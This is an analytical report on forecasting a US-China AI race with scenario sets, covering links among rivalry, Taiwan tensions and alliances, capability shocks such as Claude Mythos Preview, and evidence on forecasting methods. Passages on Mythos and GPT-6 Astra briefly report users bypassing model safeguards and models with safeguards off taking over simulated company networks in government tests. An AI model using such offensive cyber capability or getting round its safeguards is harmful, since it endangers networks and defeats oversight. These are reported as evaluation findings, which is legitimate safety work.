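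Distances are hard to compare between scenario sets with different numbers of variables. With two variables, few outcomes are more than 2.83 from the average, but with ten, about 63% are, because an outcome can be unusual in more ways. Distance also ignores direction, so an exceptionally friendly year can be as far from the average as an exceptionally hostile one.

The larger obstacle for forecasters of AI races is a lack of data. Banks have decades of daily prices, while a forecaster has few examples of a major crisis over Taiwan and none involving advanced AI. Correlations from quiet years may not hold in a crisis, when allies that usually cooperate less under pressure might suddenly unite. The method therefore suits signposts with a long record, such as trade and military flights, much better than a yes-or-no event such as the loss of an American base.

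## Do rivalry, regional tension and weak alliances occur together?

Severe US-China rivalry and regional crises tend to make each other more likely, and this is the only link among the three stress variables that the evidence clearly supports. A crisis can unite allies or split them, and the effect of rivalry on alliances is mostly a guess. There are too few similar cases to calculate these links, so forecasters have to rely on history, newspaper indexes, alliance theories and expert surveys.

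### Rivalry and regional crises

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a paper from August 2026, describes three ways smaller wars can set great powers against each other. First, great powers can end up on opposite sides. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships in the South China Sea, for instance, could trigger the American treaty to defend the Philippines. Second, smaller wars can gradually worsen relations as countries switch protectors and disinformation erodes trust between governments. Third, they give armies a place to test military AI. In Ukraine, a system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the war.

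According to the paper, such wars almost certainly speed up the development and spread of military AI, and arms-race pressure is likely to grow. It calls the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest", partly because cheap drones may favour defenders.

The finding about arms-race pressure matters more for forecasting AI governance, since a race can begin without a war. It supports a higher estimate of the chance of a race given a crisis, but not a stronger link between crises and rivalry. A forecaster who raised both because of this finding would count the pressure twice.

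The main evidence against a large effect is that dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts never led to a direct war between the superpowers. The paper attributes this to successful crisis management, not to low risk. American early-warning systems alone produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. Its model of escalation, applied to a single conflict that has already begun, is:

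$$P(\text{great-power war}) = R_{inv} \times R_{esc} \times (1 - R_{de})$$

Here $R_{inv}$ is the chance that great powers back opposing sides, $R_{esc}$ the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and $R_{de}$ the chance that they defuse the pressure. (The paper also multiplies by the rate of regional conflicts, which a yearly total needs but the risk from one conflict does not.)

With invented values of 50%, 20% and 90%, the risk is 1% per conflict. If AI gave leaders less time to think and $R_{de}$ fell from 90% to 80%, the risk would double to 2%. The chance of forty independent conflicts passing without a superpower war would be 67% at a 1% risk and 45% at a 2% risk. The lack of a superpower war during the Cold War is therefore weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

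Severe rivalry also has a much lower threshold than war, and the case for a link is stronger. The paper cites research showing that about 5% of pairs of countries account for a disproportionate share of international conflicts, so crises are concentrated among established rivals. But the link is far from perfect. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan, 2025) used an AI model to list and score important events between countries. All nine US-Soviet events listed for 1972 were cooperative, yet the Yom Kippur War put American forces on heightened nuclear alert the following year.

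### What newspaper indexes show

Newspaper data suggest that rivalry and geopolitical tension may be independent. In *U.S.-China Tension*, Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024) measured the share of articles in seven American newspapers that discussed tension between the United States and China. From 1993 to 2023, their index had almost no correlation (0.005) with a widely used index of geopolitical risk. The two indices spiked together only in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine.

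However, the general index covers wars and terrorism all over the world, so a rise in it may not reflect tension around Taiwan. For example, it rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US-China tension was low. *Rethinking GPR* splits geopolitical risk by region of origin and finds that the regional indexes diverge from the global one. A forecaster therefore needs a measure of tension around Taiwan. The US-China index did rise during disputes over the South China Sea in 2015, which suggests that nearby tensions matter more than distant ones.

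Recent evidence suggests that military exercises can raise regional tension without worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, though a blockade would test those relations much more severely. BBVA Research's *Big Data Geopolitics Monitor* (2025) reported in December that tension between China and Taiwan had increased after Chinese military exercises around the island, while US-China tension stayed low. Bremmer and Kupchan (2026), in their annual list of top risks, called a US-China conflict a "red herring" for the year. By June, Econbrowser's *Invaluable New Geopolitical Risk Indexes* (2026) noted that a measure of US-China risk had fallen a long way in a few months.

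Whether rivalry and regional tension occur together also depends on how rivalry is measured. VoxChina's *US–China Tensions* explains that the US-China index used to reflect mainly geopolitical conflicts but came to reflect the economy much more. Rivalry measured by tariffs may now be less closely related to tension over Taiwan than rivalry measured by military incidents.

Some ways of measuring tension create correlations between countries' scores. Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) calculate a risk index for each country from newspaper articles that discuss geopolitical risk and mention that country. An article about a blockade would raise the scores of both China and Taiwan if it named them both. These indexes also reflect an American view of the world because they count coverage in American newspapers.

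Fan's data have a similar problem. Five of the six US-Russian events for 2022 are hostile, and all five concern the war in Ukraine, including American military aid to Kyiv. The war did damage US-Russian relations, which is evidence that a regional war can worsen rivalry. But a forecaster who correlated these scores with a measure of fighting in Ukraine would be comparing two measures that partly record the same war.

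### Do crises bind allies or split them?

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states form alliances against whichever country threatens them most. If so, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan should push Japan, the Philippines and Australia closer to Washington.

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two fears that can divide allies. Abandonment is the fear that an ally will not help in a war, and entrapment is the fear that an ally will drag a country into a war it does not want. In a Taiwan crisis, Japan might worry that the United States would stay out, or that American use of Japanese bases would make Japan a target.

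The war in Ukraine supports both views. In 2022 the United States coordinated sweeping sanctions on Russia with the G7 and the EU, as Walt's theory would predict. In 2025 Washington temporarily froze its military and intelligence support for Kyiv. Jörn Fleck, writing in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), describes Europeans as facing "simultaneous abandonment and entrapment" by the United States and says the episode sped up their search for greater independence. Russia threatened Europe in both years, but American support had become much less predictable by 2025.

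Other evidence also suggests that a crisis can split an alliance when the protector is unreliable. Armenia moved away from Russia and towards the West after Azerbaijan's military operation in 2023, when Russia was preoccupied with Ukraine. In a survey of South Koreans, Leppo found that an unreliable ally made people trust the alliance less and want less military integration. But the survey measured public opinion, and a government under threat may have no better ally.

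Whether a crisis binds or splits American alliances may therefore depend mostly on what the United States does. In the invented example, fractured alliances have a 30% chance overall. Suppose that in a crisis there is a two-thirds chance of a firm American response, which would leave a 15% chance of fracture, and a one-third chance of a weak one, which would leave a 60% chance. The chance of fracture in a crisis is then:

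$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 15\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60\% = 30\%$$

Crises have two large effects on alliances that cancel out in this average, so a forecaster who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that crises have no effect. Once Washington had responded, the forecast should move quickly to 15% or 60%.

Allies that unite could more easily agree on chip controls or shared AI safety rules, but they might be less willing to include China.

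Public quarrels are weak evidence that an alliance is fracturing. Snyder argues that states worry less about being abandoned by an ally or dragged into its conflicts when two great powers dominate the world, and that this was a major reason disputes within NATO persisted during the Cold War. Allies could argue with less risk because neither side was likely to leave. The standoff between the United States and Denmark over Greenland is therefore weaker evidence of a fracture than a loss of military access would be. It also provides little direct evidence about Japan or the Philippines, whose cooperation would matter most in a crisis over Taiwan.

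European rearmament is just as ambiguous. In the Atlantic Council's survey of experts, 57% expected Europe to take more responsibility for its own security and achieve "strategic autonomy" by 2036, up from 31% in the survey two years earlier. Europe could be rearming to prepare for an American withdrawal, but stronger European armies could also make NATO more useful to Washington. Higher defence spending is therefore not reliable evidence that the alliance is fracturing.

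### Rivalry may hold alliances together

Severe rivalry and weak alliances may each make the other less likely. A shared rival gives allies a reason to cooperate. Allies may also feel less secure when the rivalry eases, because a United States on good terms with China might be less willing to defend them. Snyder points out that a state's choice between firmness and conciliation towards an opponent interacts with its allies' fears.

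Some of the data fit this idea. Rogers and colleagues' index of US-Japan tension, built with the same method, fell between 1993 and 2023, while US-China tension rose. Their indexes of US tension with Canada and the United Kingdom were not strongly correlated with the US-China index either. But the end of the serious US-Japan trade disputes of the early 1990s could explain the fall in the US-Japan index, even if tension with China had no effect on it.

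Chip controls are another test of whether rivalry coincides with weak alliances. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, when US-China tension was well above its long-run average. They acted under American pressure, so their apparent unity against a rival may reflect Washington's influence more than alliance cohesion.

At the end of 2025, by contrast, US-China relations were calmer and Washington was in an open dispute with a NATO ally. This fits the idea that rivalry holds alliances together, but the same US administration shaped both relationships, so its policies could have caused both changes. If they did, the combination might disappear under the next president.

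It is also unclear whether strong alliances make a US-China agreement on AI easier. Tighter chip controls could give Beijing more reason to negotiate, and united allies could help persuade other countries to accept the rules. But China might see a united bloc as an attempt to contain it, and allies might object to American concessions. An agreement negotiated without them could revive their fear of abandonment and weaken the alliances.

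This question matters because a US-China deal may be the most likely route to binding rules. In Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, the Council on Foreign Relations survey discussed earlier, experts most often chose such a deal as the catalyst for a binding multilateral agreement. The survey also found that 53% thought a US-China conflict would fragment AI governance. The case for linking rivalry to worse governance is therefore stronger than the case for linking it to weaker alliances.

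### Why correlated opinions are weak evidence

The Atlantic Council surveyed 447 experts from 72 countries in November and December 2025 about the world in 2036.

| Expectation for the next decade | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| China will try to take Taiwan by force | 70% |
| Artificial general intelligence will exist | 58% |
| NATO will no longer exist in its current form | 44% |
| The United States will no longer play the central role in NATO | 39% |
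| There will be another world war | More than 40% |

The figure for Taiwan had been 50% two years earlier. These percentages are shares of experts who answered "yes", not probabilities. If every expert thought an attack on Taiwan had a 60% chance, all of them might answer "yes", and the survey would show 100%.

The totals also do not show whether the same experts expect both an attack on Taiwan and a changed NATO. The share who expect both could be anywhere from 14% to 44% (the Fréchet bounds), and would be about 31% if the answers were independent.

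The survey's cross-tabulations, which compare answers to different questions, do show a link between American military power and alliances.

| Expectation | Among experts who expect the US to lead militarily | Among those who expect another power to lead |
|---|---|---|
| The US keeps its alliances in Europe, Asia and the Middle East | 70% | 49% |
| The US keeps its central role in NATO | 67% | 39% |

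This suggests that American military strength may be a common driver. But Markus Garlauskas of the Atlantic Council notes that even among experts who thought the United States would be the strongest military power, a clear majority expected an attack on Taiwan.

Experts' answers about two events can be correlated even if none of them believes the events are linked. In a hypothetical group, half the experts are pessimists who give a Taiwan crisis and fractured alliances a 70% chance each, and half are optimists who give each a 30% chance. All of them consider the two events independent. If asked yes or no whether each event will happen, the pessimists will answer "yes" to both and the optimists "no" to both, so the answers will be perfectly correlated.

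Someone who does not know which group is right should still learn a little from one of the events, because a crisis would suggest that the pessimists were right. The probability of both events is:

$$0.5 \times 0.7^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.29$$

Each event has a 50% chance on its own, so a crisis would raise the chance of fractured alliances from 50% to 58%. The survey answers would suggest an increase to 100%.

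Experts' backgrounds can have the same effect. The Atlantic Council's 447 respondents included 231 Americans, two Taiwanese and one Chinese citizen, so many probably follow the same news and debates. Respondents from the Global South were less likely than the others to expect American military dominance (60% against 76%) and more likely to expect a world war (48% against 40%). Combining the two groups could create a correlation between those answers that does not exist within either group, or strengthen one that does.

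Professional risk ratings may have a similar weakness. Bruegel, a European think tank, cites a study by Gala and colleagues in which a single common factor explained more than half of the variation in political risk ratings across 42 countries. This factor could reflect a real global cause, such as a worldwide turn to populism, or a change of mood among the raters. Even a real global cause would not show that US-China rivalry weakens alliances.

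### Choosing values for the forecast

The evidence does not support precise correlations, so a forecaster should test a range of values for each pair of variables. The ranges below are illustrative judgements for the invented example, in which severe rivalry has a 50% chance, a crisis 20% and fractured alliances 30%.

| Pair | Support for a link | Range to test | Resulting chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
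| Severe rivalry and a crisis | Good for the direction, poor for the size | A crisis is 20% to 35% likely under severe rivalry | 10% to 17.5% |
| A crisis and fractured alliances | Evidence for both directions | Fracture is 15% to 60% likely in a crisis | 3% to 12% |
| Severe rivalry and fractured alliances | Mostly a guess | Fracture is 25% to 35% likely under severe rivalry | 12.5% to 17.5% |

The first range starts at independence because the argument that rivalry makes crises less likely is weak, while the other ranges extend on both sides of independence. The middle row has the widest range, with its highest joint probability four times its lowest, so better evidence about how allies would behave in a crisis would be especially valuable. US commitments to Japan and the Philippines before a crisis, and the US response in the first few days of one, would be useful signposts.

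## What a sudden jump in AI capability does to a scenario set

A capability shock is a sudden, widely noticed jump in what AI systems can do or in who can build them. It could make severe US-China rivalry, a regional crisis and fractured alliances more likely at the same time, even if none of the three affects the others. A forecaster can add the shock to the scenario set as another variable, treat it as a common driver of the others, or keep it outside the set as a wildcard.

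Sullivan and Feldman make capability a variable by including whether AI progress leads to superintelligence among the three questions that define their eight worlds. This works well when a jump in capability changes what governments are competing for, because the forecaster can then give a race different probabilities with and without the jump, for every combination of the other variables. But it also makes the table bigger. In the invented example, adding a fourth two-state variable increases the number of joint scenarios from 8 to 16 and the number of judgements from 15 to 31.

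Treating the jump as a common driver is better when it changes the other variables. Sullivan and Feldman's own variables are linked in this way, since they expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence. A forecaster who treated superintelligence and a Chinese race as independent would miss that link. In a common-driver model, the forecaster estimates the probability of each of the other variables twice, once with the jump and once without. If the jump is the only thing connecting those variables, seven probabilities determine all 16 joint scenarios, whereas a full grid needs 15.

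The argument for a wildcard is that nobody can describe the next breakthrough well enough to give it a probability. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) recommends testing organisations against extreme events, such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption, because past trends give little warning of shocks. The aim is to recover quickly from any surprise rather than predict a particular one. That is sensible for a ministry testing its plans, but a forecaster who leaves shocks out of the forecast can't know how much to change it when one occurs.

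AI shocks may also be too common to count as wildcards. DeepSeek's reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the latest advances in cyberattack all arrived within two years. At that rate, another shock of the same size is almost certain before 2030. A forecaster who gives a shock only a 25% chance, as in the calculation below, must therefore mean something much bigger, such as a jump that leads Washington or Beijing to declare that AI has overturned the military balance.

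### One cause behind three stresses

There are reasons to expect a shock of that size to worsen all three variables. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war, and that the mere fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. A shock could also affect Taiwan through the chip trade. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The moderator's judgement illustrates how this could happen but doesn't show how likely it is. Alliances could suffer if the leading country kept its best systems from its allies.

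Suppose a shock has a 25% chance of happening by 2030. The other figures are also invented, and they keep the marginal probabilities of the three stresses at 50%, 20% and 30%.

| | With a shock | Without a shock | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe US-China rivalry | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Regional crisis | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| Fractured US alliances | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| All three stresses | 12.6% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
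| Open race | 35.2% | 20.1% | 23.9% |

The model assumes that the stresses are independent once the forecaster knows whether a shock has happened. The chance of all three with a shock is therefore 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.45 = 12.6%, and without one it is 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 1.5%. Weighting these by the chance of a shock gives the overall figure:

$$0.25 \times 12.6\% + 0.75 \times 1.5\% \approx 4.3\%$$

That is higher than the 3% under full independence, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from futures with a shock. The last row of the table uses the simpler version of the example, in which the chance of an open race depends only on the number of stresses.

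Before anyone knows whether a shock will happen, including the common driver raises the forecast probability of a race only from 23.4% to 23.9%. Once the forecaster sees a shock, the forecast rises to 35.2%, although no crisis has begun and no alliance has broken. The ministry that starts costly preparations at 25% would then act at once. A forecaster who treated the stresses as independent of the shock would still forecast 23.4%.

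The model has no direct link between rivalry and crises, although that link has better evidence than any other link among the stresses. A fuller version would assign a higher probability to a crisis under severe rivalry, with or without a shock.

### How a shock changes the chance of a race within each scenario

A shock can also affect the outcome directly. Even with the same rivalry, crisis and alliances, a race might be more likely if both governments had just seen what the winner would gain, or less likely if they had just seen how dangerous the technology was. The table shows both possibilities, with invented figures for a world in which a shock has happened.

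| Stresses present | Probability after a shock | Chance of a race if the shock changes only the stresses | If it also encourages racing | If it also encourages restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| One | 38.3% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Two | 42.0% | 40% | 55% | 20% |
| Three | 12.6% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Forecast of an open race | | 35.2% | 47.0% | 17.6% |

In the last column, a race is less likely after a shock than without one (20.1%), even though the shock makes every stress more likely. The overall chance of a race stays at 20.1% if the shock cuts the chance of a race within each scenario by about 43%. Forecasters therefore cannot tell from the stress variables alone whether a shock makes a race more likely.

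Raising the original chances of 10% to 80% for futures with a shock could count the shock twice. If those chances were averages that already allowed for a possible shock, they also need to be lowered for futures without one.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek's release changed beliefs about who could build advanced AI more than beliefs about what AI could do. The timing of American chip controls suggests that evidence of China catching up does not always push Washington towards a race, because the broadest controls came before the release. Earlier that month, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American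 partners and allies.

The government later made it easier to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, which include a cap on exported computing power at half of what goes to American customers. The change of president explains this loosening better than DeepSeek does. It also explains much of the deterioration in US-China relations in 2025, when President Trump escalated a trade war.

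DeepSeek had no obvious effect on safety talks either. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). The two governments did not agree to resume their official AI dialogue until May 2026, sixteen months after DeepSeek's release.

It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek moved published forecasts. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI. But one of the largest shifts they report came before DeepSeek. AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023. The share of experts in the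 Atlantic Council's surveys who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force also rose, from 50% in late 2023 to 65% in late 2024 and 70% in late 2025, but most of that rise came before DeepSeek's release.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Mythos's capabilities came as a shock. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

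The American government first tried to control access. By 17 April the White House was seeking to expand its own use of Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the White House soon opposed wider civilian access. A week before that, a White House office had accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model to imitate a more advanced one.

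In May the US and Chinese governments moved closer together. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported from the Beijing summit that they would set up a protocol to keep the best models away from dangerous non-state groups. A week earlier, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had called for such talks because of Mythos. The summit did not address chip controls, partly because China was in less of a hurry to get relief from them, according to *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (MLex, 2026).

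Mythos probably influenced the summit's agenda more than the decision to hold it. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes the summit as the start of a year of high-level meetings. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered another explanation, that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead.

Chip policy changed little that spring. On 31 May the Commerce Department confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces that requirement to 2023.

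The clearest sign of harm to alliances came on 12 June, when the administration told Anthropic to restrict Mythos and its consumer version, Fable 5, to US citizens. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites suspicions that a China-linked group had obtained Mythos. Companies including Amazon had also warned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The order cut off close allies, many of which already relied on Mythos for cybersecurity. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a former White House adviser who found this "baffling" while Washington was willing to loosen chip controls on China. Two weeks later the government let some trusted partners use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

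A shock can therefore strain alliances, as the common-driver model assumes. But a dispute over access to software is much less serious than the loss of a military base, the kind of event that would count as a fractured alliance in the example. There is little evidence on forecasts here too. The Council on Foreign Relations published its expert survey in July, three months after Mythos, but a single survey cannot show whether opinions had changed.

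### Cyberattacks and chip rules, autumn 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

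The US government had already tightened its chip controls when that result appeared. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for the trained parameters of AI models.

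A forecaster might take the rule as proof that better AI leads to tighter controls, but there are several other explanations:

- A scandal had just broken over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company.
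- The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to control remote access to chips.
- The Treasury had criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly on Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

In its announcement, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule was meant to close a loophole in existing restrictions and did not mention any new AI capability. Morrison Foerster sees the rule as part of an expansion of controls that began in October 2022, before any of the three shocks. Officials may have known about the new cyber capabilities before the public did, which could have made them more willing to act, but they would probably have issued the rule anyway.

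Talks continued alongside the new controls. In September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to improve military crisis communication, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. The chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and a "fragile rapprochement". Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action using AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said American companies had to keep their lead to defend against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global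 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows the limits of the cooperation.

The effect on allies is uncertain. Singapore and Thailand, both long-standing American security partners, now face licence requirements, and Senate bills would force the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. These measures don't amount to a break with these countries, and concern about diverted chips explains them without a sudden jump in AI capability.

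### What the three cases do to the model

The common-driver model gives severe rivalry an 80% chance after a shock. Three friendly summits in the year of Mythos do not fit that well. Suppose a forecaster had given equal weight to this model and to one in which a shock leaves the chance of severe rivalry at 50%. If the forecaster counts 2026 as a year of milder rivalry, the weight on the common-driver model falls from 50% to 29%:

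$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.29$$

That is a fairly large change for one case. A cautious forecaster would make a smaller one because the two governments had planned the summits for other reasons. Mythos was also a smaller shock than the one in the model. If a shock had no effect on rivalry but still worsened the other two stresses, the forecast of an open race after one would be 29.4% instead of 35.2%.

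The cases also suggest separating shocks that reveal a shared threat from those that put one country far ahead. A model that finds flaws in every country's software threatens both China and the United States, which gives them a reason to talk. Carnegie argued in May that Chinese models would probably soon match Mythos, and that either country's models could cause catastrophic harm anywhere. A large lead would give the country behind a reason to race, and Sullivan and Feldman expect China to change course overnight in that situation.

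If both kinds of shock are equally likely, the forecast is about 32%, the average of the 47.0% and 17.6% in the earlier table. Once it is clear which kind has occurred, the forecaster should move toward the figure for that kind. Useful signs would be whether the rival can copy the advance within months, and whether officials in both capitals describe it mainly as a danger or as a prize.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so neither country would suddenly face defeat. Mazarr accepts that one profound threshold could change this, and also expects a series of smaller alarms, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. Gradual progress can still look sudden to governments. The Astra models succeeded every time on the network that their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never beat.

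### How often to rebuild the set

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes with 50% success. In November 2026 it reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. Earlier that year, Sarma and colleagues had cited a doubling time of about seven months. If a team revises its scenario set once a year, the horizon grows about threefold between revisions at the seven-month rate and tenfold at the 3.6-month rate.

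Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously and setting concrete triggers for reassessment. One trigger is AI that can complete a software project that takes several weeks on its own. If that means 80 hours of work, AI would reach that point in a little under six months on METR's trend. Another trigger is the automation of more than half of AI research, which would be harder for outsiders to detect. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

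Some parts of a scenario set need revising more often than others. The probabilities of the stresses can change whenever a signpost does, such as a cancelled summit or a new chip rule. The chances of a race within each scenario should be reassessed after any shock, because a shock can change how governments respond to the same conditions. The variables themselves should change only when one is no longer uncertain or an important one is missing. For example, if superintelligence came within reach, Sullivan and Feldman would drop the question of whether AI progress will level off, which would then be irrelevant, and ask instead whether superintelligence will be beneficial or dangerous.

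Frequent rebuilding makes forecasts hard to compare, because they come from sets with different variables. The forecaster can limit this problem by keeping the definition of an open race fixed and running the old and new sets side by side for a few months. The numbers should also change after a period without a shock. If a shock was equally likely at any time over four years and none has occurred in the first two, the chance of one in the remaining two years falls from 25% to about 13%, and the forecast of a race falls from 23.9% to about 22%.

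A trigger should start a review without determining its result. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating capability milestones as trip wires, because AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable and no single one changed policy dramatically. They also point out that forecasts can influence the events they predict, as Moore's law did when chipmakers adopted it as a target. A government that publishes a higher probability of an arms race after every impressive new model could encourage its rival to prepare for one.

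## Have scenario sets improved forecasts?

A scenario set might make forecasts more accurate, or it might help a government prepare. These are separate benefits, since it may be sensible to prepare for a crisis that never comes. There is little evidence on either. Researchers have tested scenario training and crowd forecasts of the trends behind a scenario set, but there seems to be no experiment comparing forecasters who use a full grid of combinations with forecasters who don't.

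### The three worlds of 2025

Enough time has passed to check CSET's three worlds, which combined US-China tensions with the fortunes of the American AI industry. The table makes a rough comparison of their predictors with public events. A stricter check would use Foretell's own metrics, such as visa counts and job postings.

| Predictor | What happened by the end of 2025 | Worlds it fits |
|---|---|---|
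| US-China tensions | A trade war with tariffs above 100% in the spring, then a calmer end to the year | Domestic & Securitized; Tense Economic-Security Balance |
| Defence investment in AI | Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for four leading AI companies | Domestic & Securitized; Tense Economic-Security Balance |
| Commercial investment in AI | A boom, with one AI company reaching a valuation of $500 billion | Virtually Integrated; Tense Economic-Security Balance |
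| Skilled migration | A new $100,000 fee for many H-1B visas | Domestic & Securitized; partly Tense Economic-Security Balance |
| Remote work | A jump in remote software jobs in 2020, but no clear verdict for 2025 | Unclear |

Tense Economic-Security Balance came closest to what happened, as the only one of the three scenarios to combine rising tensions with a thriving AI industry. Economic and security interests did pull American policy in opposite directions, for example over chip exports. Domestic & Securitized was wrong on two central points, that the American and Chinese economies would separate almost completely and that private funding for AI would disappear. Virtually Integrated was right about the AI boom but wrong about relations with China for most of the year.

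Even the closest world was wrong on several details. Aiken and Page described a boom driven by public interest in health screening, driverless cars and factory robots after the pandemic, but the actual boom came mainly from general-purpose language models. They described growing friction between technology companies and the Pentagon, while in reality leading AI companies signed contracts with it. In their scenario, the debate over privacy and security also reshaped American party politics, but there is little sign that it did.

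Which scenario fits best also depends on the date. One index showed low US-China tension in December 2025, so someone who looked only at that month might have chosen the Virtually Integrated scenario.

One success is weak evidence for the method. Someone who picked one of the three worlds at random had a one-in-three chance of picking the closest. Page and colleagues named two worlds as the most likely, which raised the chance to two in three. Even if they had given each of those two worlds 45%, and 5% each to Virtually Integrated and the world they omitted, the result would have been only 1.8 times as likely under their forecast as under one that gave all four worlds 25%. The fairly good grades for *AI 2027* are also weak evidence because they come from a single case.

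### Foretell's crowd against the trend lines

Foretell's forecasts of individual trends offer a larger sample. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* compares the crowd's forecasts with computer projections on 16 metrics. The crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projections' was about 0.55, where 1 is the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For US-China trade in 2020, the crowd correctly expected less than the projected $635 billion but overestimated the shortfall, forecasting $510 billion when the true figure was $560 billion.

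The crowd did better than the projections on eight metrics and worse on three, with five ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would happen about 23% of the time. CSET also warns that some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer. For 2020 figures such as trade, forecasters who read the news could also allow for the pandemic, whereas the trend lines were based only on earlier years.

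The crowd's mistakes are relevant to the three worlds. It expected Pentagon spending on AI contracts and grants to be well above the trend, and the spending came in below it. Rising defence investment was one of the predictors that had led the team to favour the two tense worlds, so the team picked the right pair partly for a reason that was wrong in the short run. (Another version of the post, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, singles out only the misses on facial recognition, so the defence result needs some caution.)

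None of this tests whether combining trends into scenarios improves forecasts. A crowd could forecast each of the 16 metrics well and still misjudge which outcomes are likely to occur together.

### Training people to think in scenarios

The Good Judgment Project ran the best experiment while competing in a forecasting tournament held by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012. The project randomly assigned 1,593 people to training in scenarios, training in probability or no training. Within each of these groups, it also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and about three-quarters were American.

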